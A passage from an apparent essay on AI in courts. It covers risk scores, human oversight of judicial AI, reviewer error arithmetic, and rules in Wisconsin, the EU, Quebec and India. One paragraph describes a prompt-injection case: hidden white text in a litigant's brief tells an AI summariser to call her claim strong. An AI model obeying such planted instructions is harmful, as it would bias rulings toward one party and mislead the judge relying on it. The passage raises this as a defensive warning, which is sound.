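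Legal change is a clearer example of what a court could lose. Until 1932, a British consumer generally could not sue a manufacturer for negligence without a contract. May Donoghue became ill after drinking ginger beer that, she said, had a decomposed snail in the bottle. A friend had bought it for her, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords ruled in her favour by three to two, and much of the modern law of negligence grew from that ruling. A program trained on earlier cases might well have predicted that she would lose, and a court that measured accuracy by agreement with precedent would have considered that prediction correct. A later program might be able to propose such changes, but it would then be making law, and people would need a reason to accept that law beyond the quality of the proposals.

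In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman describe how courts might give up such flexibility without deciding to. They distinguish equitable justice, which adapts rules to individual cases, from codified justice, which favours standard rules applied the same way to everyone. AI is better suited to codified justice. As people see more codified justice, they may come to expect uniform decisions and regard discretion as a defect. Research on AI judges already uses language that encourages this view. Posner and Saran, following Klerman and Spamann, count any departure from the law as an "error", though they admit that a judge applying a loose standard may have been using discretion the law gave her.

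People may want codified justice, and Congress chose more of it when it created the Sentencing Commission. Re and Solow-Niederman worry instead about a gradual shift toward it that nobody votes for. Courts may lose the habit of making exceptions before anyone has argued that exceptions are bad.

### Huq's doubts

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered several justifications for a legal right to a human decision, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the idea that the state should treat them as individuals. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right in general, because human decisions can be inaccurate and badly explained, and governments already decide many things by general categories. Huq would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court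 if a system was unfair or inaccurate.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends human judges on the grounds that machines are biased or opaque, because better machines would not have those faults. It is less of a problem for role-reversibility, which does not depend on how well humans or machines decide. Huq's conclusion is also about a general right, so it leaves room for a narrower one in, say, murder trials. To enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine, someone has to be able to tell when a machine is badly calibrated. If the courts that heard such claims depended on the same software, the right might be worth very little.

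### If the machine were better at everything

Suppose a machine decided more accurately than any judge and also gave better reasons. Some arguments for human judges would then disappear.

| Reason for keeping human judges | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| They make fewer mistakes | Nothing |
| They notice when a rule leads to injustice | Nothing, if the machine notices too |
| Losing parties accept their decisions more readily | Depends on what people get used to |
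| They answer for their decisions | Part of it, because officials could answer for the system but not for each ruling |
| They live under the law they apply | All of it |
| They can check whether the machine still works | All of it, unless someone else can |

Public acceptance is the least predictable of these. Peluso Lopes cites research showing that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they had a chance to speak and felt that the authority respected them and was trying to be fair. A machine may not make them feel this way, even if it decides well. Sumption expects people to accept unfavourable decisions less readily from a machine. But attitudes to new technology can change quickly. Volokh points out that Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in a 1969 poll to 60% in 1978. If acceptance were the only reason to have human judges, that reason might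 disappear once people got used to machines.

Role-reversibility would still be a reason to keep human judges, but keeping them could mean more wrong verdicts. Suppose judges convict or acquit wrongly in 5% of criminal trials and the machine in 2%. Keeping the judges would then mean 30 more wrong verdicts in every 1,000 trials. It would be hard to justify a wrongful conviction to an innocent prisoner on the ground that the judge could in principle go to prison too. If the difference were only one wrong verdict in 10,000 trials, role-reversibility would be much easier to defend. Results-based and other values can therefore both matter, and most people would probably give up some of one for enough of the other.

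No real court would have those figures, because courts seldom learn which verdicts were wrong. The thought experiment assumes that the machine is better, but a real court would need to check, and people would still have to decide a sample of cases themselves to do so. This reason for protecting judgement is about results, like most of the case for machines, but it gets stronger as courts hand over more decisions. It also supports Zhang's concern about dependence without relying on any claim about free will. However, it would not require every judge to decide every case unaided, and a few hundred well-trained reviewers might be enough.

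### Small claims and criminal trials

The case for a machine judge looks strongest in small disputes over money. A wrong decision about an unpaid bill can usually be corrected with a payment, and many claimants would otherwise wait for years or give up. Buckland suggests that a trained clerk or an algorithm could handle thousands of formulaic matters, such as straightforward traffic offences and money claims. Volokh would start with arbitration between businesses that agree to it, since they may care more about speed and cost than about human empathy. Role-reversibility matters little in a contract dispute between two companies, because neither could go to prison.

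Small claims are not always simple, though, and the parties are often unequal. A typical case might be between a tenant and a property company. If language models favour corporations, as Patel and colleagues tentatively found, this bias would affect the cases where courts are most tempted to use them. The tenant may also have accepted AI arbitration in a lease she had no chance to negotiate. A right to have a person rehear the case would help, provided it was cheap and she knew about it.

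The case for a human decision is strongest in criminal trials, where the state can condemn someone and lock him up. A wrongly convicted person cannot get those years back, and mercy and role-reversibility matter far more than they do in a dispute over a bill. However, innocent defendants also have the most to gain from accuracy. If defendants could choose between a human judge and a machine that everyone believed was more accurate, choosing the human would look like an admission of guilt. The seriousness of what a person stands to lose is a better guide to when a human should decide than whether the case is criminal or civil, since a fixed parking fine is also a punishment, but few people would insist on discussing it with a judge.

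Giving small cases to machines would also deprive new judges of the practice they need for large ones. If machines decided disputes over deposits and damaged cars, a judge's first contested case might be one that could send someone to prison.

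## What meaningful human control requires

A judge controls a ruling only if she would have ruled differently given a good reason to, and can explain the ruling to someone it harms. Her signature shows that she is formally responsible for the ruling, but a court can put a judge in charge of every case and still leave the outcomes to software.

### From weapons to courts

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, called for such control over every individual attack. The group argued that a soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Diplomats took up the phrase in United Nations talks from 2014. It spread partly because it was vague, so countries that disagreed about which weapons to ban could all accept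 it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea of meaningful human control more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsibility, which is whether the process behind a decision responds to reasons. They applied it to people and machines working together, and set two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the outcomes respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

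In a court, the relevant reasons are the ones judges must consider by law. A supplier's wish to keep a customer is also a human reason, but a criminal sentence influenced by it is not under the right people's control.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Suppose a legislature publishes a formula for parking fines, and an official who understands the formula answers for the results and corrects it when it treats someone unfairly. That system might satisfy both conditions without a judge. Having a judge approve every output of a program might not satisfy either condition if she can't follow how the program works.

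### A risk score and a signed draft

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Public Safety Assessment gives the defendant a poor score because he missed two hearings last year. He explains that he had no way of getting to court, and that he now lives with his sister, who will drive him. The formula has no factor for either fact. The judge's decision tracks a reason that the formula misses if she weighs the sister's offer and would release the defendant if she believed it. Her decision does not track that reason if she detains everyone with that score, even if she spends a long time on the file.

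The judge can add up the nine factors by hand, so she can tell the defendant exactly what counted against him. She couldn't do this with a COMPAS score, because the company keeps the weights secret. An employee of the company might know the weights but wouldn't know about the sister, so neither the employee nor the judge could fully explain the decision.

A generated draft can fail both conditions more completely. In the earlier example, a landlord knew about an unauthorised subtenant in March but kept accepting rent until September. Suppose the judge asks for a draft ordering the eviction, finds it persuasive and signs it, although it doesn't mention the rent. If the landlord had refused the rent from March onwards, his case would have been much stronger, yet the judgment might have been word for word the same, so it did not respond to the fact that mattered most. If the tenant's lawyer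 asks why the rent made no difference, the judge will have to think about it for the first time.

Control comes in degrees, however, and the two conditions don't define how much is enough. A judge who notices one in three decisive omissions has some control, but a court has to count errors to find out whether her review protects anyone.

### Why a signature is not control

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows what happens under four kinds of review.

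| What the judge does | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Catches 40% of the wrong ones, spoils 2% of the right ones | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| Catches 10% of the wrong ones, spoils 2% of the right ones | 10 | 18 | 108 |

The random reviewer overrides 50 recommendations (5%) and adds 40 errors, while the careful reviewer overrides 58 (5.8%) and removes 22 errors. An inspector who saw only the override rates would think they were doing much the same job.

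The last row shows what could happen if the careful reviewer's skill declined, as may have happened to some doctors and accountants. She would still override 28 recommendations, so she would seem to be exercising independent judgement, but the court would make fewer errors without her. Because she can wrongly override any of the 900 right recommendations, she has to catch at least 18% of the wrong ones to avoid adding to the court's errors overall.

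The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer who catches 40% of errors corrects 8 but wrongly changes about 20 correct recommendations, which leaves about 32 errors instead of 20. She may also catch less than 40%, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

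This arithmetic treats every recommendation as right or wrong, which suits predictions better than sentencing decisions. A judge who shows leniency to a nineteen-year-old despite his high score hasn't made an error by departing from the recommendation if the law lets her consider his youth.

Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting a tool's correct output and rejecting its incorrect output. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) points out that how often people do each can be measured. Williams considers the rate at which people catch incorrect output more critical, and finds that existing studies of legal AI don't measure how easy its errors are to detect.

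Williams also separates errors in a draft, such as an invented case, from omissions, such as a missing precedent. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. If 40 of the 100 errors are omissions, a reviewer who checks only what the drafts contain can catch at most 60, unless experience makes her suspect that something is missing.

Even errors that are easy to check can survive a second review. In October 2025 an Indian customs official fined a diamond trader 4.25 billion rupees, relying on precedents that did not exist or he had misdescribed. The Gujarat High Court rejected the trader's challenge in January 2026. India's Supreme Court cancelled the penalty in September, the news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) reported in Hindi.

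### What American and European law secures

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that studies have questioned whether they treat minorities fairly.

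The duty to give independent reasons helps with tracing, because someone has to defend the sentence without pointing to the score. It helps less with tracking, since a judge anchored by a "high risk" label can nearly always find something in the file to justify a severe sentence. The ruling does not require anyone to check whether the warnings change what judges do.

European data protection law focuses on whether a person decided at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise automation with safeguards. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal cases, but a separate directive on law enforcement contains a similar rule.

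European data protection authorities have said that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rules harder to avoid in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything because it only calculated a credit score, and a bank refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

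If the same reasoning applied to courts, a risk score would count as the decision when judges relied on it heavily enough, no matter who signed the ruling. But the court didn't say how much reliance is enough. A high rate of agreement with the score is also weaker evidence of reliance for a judge than for a bank with a fixed cutoff, because the judge may reach the same conclusion by reading the file.

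The EU's AI Act regulates the tools more directly, classing as high-risk those meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. This category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard it and stop the system. A court that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

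Article 14 even requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But the sentencing experiment with loaded dice suggests that awareness may not help much. Gultekin-Várkonyi fears that guarantees of explanation and oversight will remain largely formal unless people have effective ways to examine a system's output.

The Act also has gaps that matter for courts. It classifies a system mainly by the purpose its supplier intends, so the high-risk duties may not cover an ordinary chatbot on a judge's phone. It exempts some systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions, as long as they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A supplier could argue that a deviation alert qualifies because it appears only after the judge has written her draft. If the alerts go to her superiors, the judge would have good reason to argue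 that they are meant to influence her. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so many sentencing tools may not qualify.

### Quebec's recommendations

Quebec's courts set much stricter limits in August 2026. The heads of all four branches of the province's courts signed the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which tells judges not to use generative AI if its purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, interpret disputed facts, decide which facts are relevant or formulate the reasons. New York's position is less strict, as an advisory committee there accepts that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgement, according to Williams.

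Quebec judges may use AI to correct the language of texts they have already written, except draft judgments. The Canadian Press and Lee both report this permission but omit the exception, which appears in the official text. Judges may also ask AI for a chronology of facts they have already identified or a purely descriptive summary of a document. This looks stricter than the Superior Court's approach a year earlier, when some 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, according to *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025).

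The rule on chronologies would help with the ladder case described earlier, in which software left out the invoice showing that the employer had replaced the ladder. If a judge has to identify the facts first, she has to read the file and may find the invoice. The rule on summaries is less convincing. The courts distinguish descriptive selection, which reports what someone said or wrote, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant. But a two-page summary of a forty-page statement has to omit most of it, and choosing what to omit depends on some view of what matters. A judge who checks every sentence of the summary against the source may still not notice what was omitted.

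The courts also warn judges that the parties' documents may contain hidden instructions to an AI tool. For example, a litigant could add a line of white text to her brief that tells the software to describe her claim as strong. The software's summary would then respond to human reasons, but only to the reasons of one party.

An optional checklist in the annex comes closest to testing for control. It covers whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, recorded that analysis, and could reject any suggestion without giving a reason. In some Chinese courts, by contrast, judges have to justify departing from the software's prediction.

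All of this is advisory. In their announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the courts call the guidelines recommendations, and the checklist has no normative force. A judge who ignores them and makes no visible mistake will probably never have to explain herself, because she isn't required to tell the parties that she used AI. Quebec does have binding law on delegation. A court relied on it to annul the arbitration award built on invented authorities, as The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports, but those authorities had made the delegation easy to detect.

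### India's draft regulations

India proposes binding rules that combine strict bans with strong encouragement. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, published as a draft on 3 June, would apply to every court and many tribunals. The court later extended the comment period (*Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). The chief justice still described the rules as a draft on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

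The draft bans all risk scores, whether for bail, reoffending or the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax this ban. It also bans using AI to predict how a dispute will end or, unless another law authorises it, to monitor judges continuously. The ban on risk scores prevents judges from deferring to a score, but it also rules out any benefit a good score might bring, including the fairer choice of whom to detain that Kleinberg and colleagues thought possible in New York.

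For other tools, the safeguards are less secure than they appear. The draft bars AI from performing adjudication or sentencing without a "human in the loop", which it defines as mandatory human review and verification. That could be read as allowing AI to do either if a person reviews the result. Elsewhere, the officer using a tool may skip verification by recording reasons in writing. It is unclear from the draft whether "lack of time" would be an adequate reason for a judge with forty files.

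The draft also creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. A court that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons, and the restriction must be reasonable. The court must therefore justify its caution even if nobody has measured how well judges catch the tool's mistakes.

The Indian draft would give parties more than Quebec's guidelines do. Courts would have to tell them when an AI tool materially assisted in ways that might affect their proceedings. Each court would also keep a register of its systems, audit them at least once a year and maintain a tested manual procedure in case one failed. However, the audits would have to be done in-house, and courts could not share the code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. Regular tests of the manual procedure would show whether a court could keep running without the tool, but not how well its judges decided cases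 without it.

Some Indian high courts already have their own rules on AI. Kerala's high court bars the use of generative AI to draft judgments, while Gujarat's uses predictive software to manage its caseload, according to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*. Researchers could learn from this difference by comparing judges' unaided work in the two states after a few years.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it asks of the judge | What the parties learn |
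|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Binding in Wisconsin | Give independent reasons for the sentence | The score and the warnings, but not the weights |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding, but not in criminal cases | Make a real decision, unless an exception applies | That a decision was automated, and the logic behind it |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties due in December 2027 | Oversee the tool, with suitable training | That a high-risk system assisted in a decision about them |
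| Quebec's guidelines | Recommendations | Reason and write without AI | Nothing |
| India's draft | Not in force | Verify the output, or record reasons for not doing so | That a tool materially assisted |

### Green's objection

None of these rules requires a court to measure how many of a tool's errors its judges catch. Ben Green, an American scholar who also ran the experiment with Chen on risk scores, regards this as a flaw in the whole approach. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such tools. His argument runs roughly like this:

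1. Governments use human oversight to justify adopting tools that would otherwise be too risky.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what this oversight requires.
3. The oversight therefore doesn't correct the tools' faults.
4. It still reassures the public and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility.
5. So it makes harmful tools easier to adopt.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. India's presumption in favour of adoption puts the burden of proof on those who oppose it.

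The New York record supports him on a smaller scale. Williams found that lawyers and courts there repeatedly ask for error rates and independent tests of legal AI that don't exist. Instead, the rules prescribe training, checklists and careful review. Approval by the court system's technology division means that a tool is technically safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task. A judge could easily mistake this approval for evidence that the tool is good at legal research.

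The second premise is open to challenge. Some of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues improved on the algorithm's recommendations, so the claim that people can't oversee these tools is too strong. Much of the other evidence comes from lay people in experiments or from officials who work under superiors. But Green only needs to show that oversight fails with some judges, because a court would still have to find out which judges can do it before relying on them as a safeguard.

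Others reply that a person in the process may serve purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including respecting people's dignity, giving reasons and slowing a process down. A defendant may want a judge to hear about his sister even if the judge's review doesn't reduce the overall number of errors. This is a good reason to keep the hearing, but it doesn't justify telling him that the hearing protects him from a faulty score. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's role and design the system so that the person can carry it out.

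### Elish's crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then handed them control in a confusing emergency.

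The Quebec and Indian rules could have the same effect. Quebec's judges may not blame the tool for any error, and an Indian officer could not defend a seriously wrong decision by pointing to an opaque system or a hallucination. Suppose a court buys a drafting tool, leaves posts empty and expects each judge to check 30 drafts in a six-hour day, which allows 12 minutes for each. If a judge misses an error, the rules make her responsible, while the officials who set her workload have broken no rule about AI.

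The usual reply is that judges must remain responsible, because they would check less carefully if they could blame the software. Judges also have more power than most operators. A pilot can't choose another autopilot mid-flight, but a judge can often refuse a draft and write her own. Many legal systems protect judges from being sued for their rulings, so when a judge misses an error, most of the harm falls on the person she has ruled against. In the rulings by Neals and Wingate, some of the blame went to an intern and a clerk.

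Elish's argument doesn't require excusing the judge. The tracing condition requires at least one responsible person but allows several. A court could hold the judge responsible for reading the file, its managers for giving her enough time, and whoever approved the tool for knowing how often it fails. If judges miss an error because nobody could have checked 30 drafts in six hours, an inquiry should start with the managers.

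### Practices that could keep judges in control

Planting errors is the best way to test whether judges' review works. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to some X-ray pictures and then tells the screener whether she caught them. The added images also make her see threats more often, which may help her stay alert. Courts should plant errors in closed files, because an error in a live case could harm someone if nobody caught it.

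The test would take little of the court's time. If 20 judges each reviewed five flawed drafts, at an hour per draft, they would spend 100 hours, or 0.3% of the court's annual capacity at 1,650 hours of casework per judge. If they caught 40 of the 100 errors, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 10%, but five drafts are too few to show much about any individual judge. The court would also have to include correct drafts, or judges could do well by rejecting everything. If judges wrongly changed 2% of correct recommendations, measuring that rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 of them, which is practical for short bail recommendations but not for long judgments.

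Judges could also record a provisional decision before they see the tool's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one in which people made their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them less. The participants were not judges and were assessing the nutritional content of meals, so the effect in court could differ.

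If a provisional decision takes three minutes and a judge hears 600 cases a year, it takes her 30 hours a year, or just under 2% of her time. The record would also let the court see how often she changed her mind after reading the advice. A one-line note is enough for a bail decision, but a judge who wants to test her reasoning would have to write more. For a full judgment, that could use up much of the time that a drafting tool saves. Quebec's courts admit that the checking required may cancel out the apparent gains in efficiency.

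There is less direct evidence for having judges regularly decide cases without the tool, because nobody has yet shown how much practice they need. It also costs more. If a tool cuts the time per case by a third, a case without it takes 50% longer, so a court that decided one case in ten without the tool would need 5% more judicial time, or one extra judge for every 20. The court should choose those cases at random. Otherwise busy judges would pick the easy ones, and the court couldn't fairly compare aided and unaided rulings. The extra judges would also make it easier for the court to give up the tool or resist a supplier that raised its price.

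Telling the parties that a court used AI takes almost no effort, but its value depends on what the court tells them. "This court may use AI" gives a lawyer no idea where to look for errors. A more useful notice would name the tool and its version and describe how it was used, such as to produce a chronology after the judge had read the file. In Neals's court, the defendants' lawyers found the errors without such a notice. But a notice can't help lawyers find an omission in a document they never see, and some judges may avoid admitting that they used AI if they expect disclosure to provoke appeals. I know of no trial showing that disclosure makes rulings more accurate.

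Giving the defence access to the tool would let the person most affected test it. The American law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom a parole board refused to release after he received a high COMPAS score. He discovered that one of the answers about him was wrong, but he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score because the weight given to each answer was secret.

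A court could solve this problem without publishing the formula by letting the defence change one answer and run the calculation again. Suppliers may object that enough reruns would reveal the weights, but a judge could limit the number or order the lawyers to keep the results confidential. If a judge used a tool to generate a draft, the defence could ask for the instructions she gave it and the documents she uploaded, although she could reasonably refuse if these revealed her deliberations. Defendants without lawyers would benefit least, since many wouldn't know what to ask for. The court could run the corrected calculation for them whenever they said an answer was wrong.
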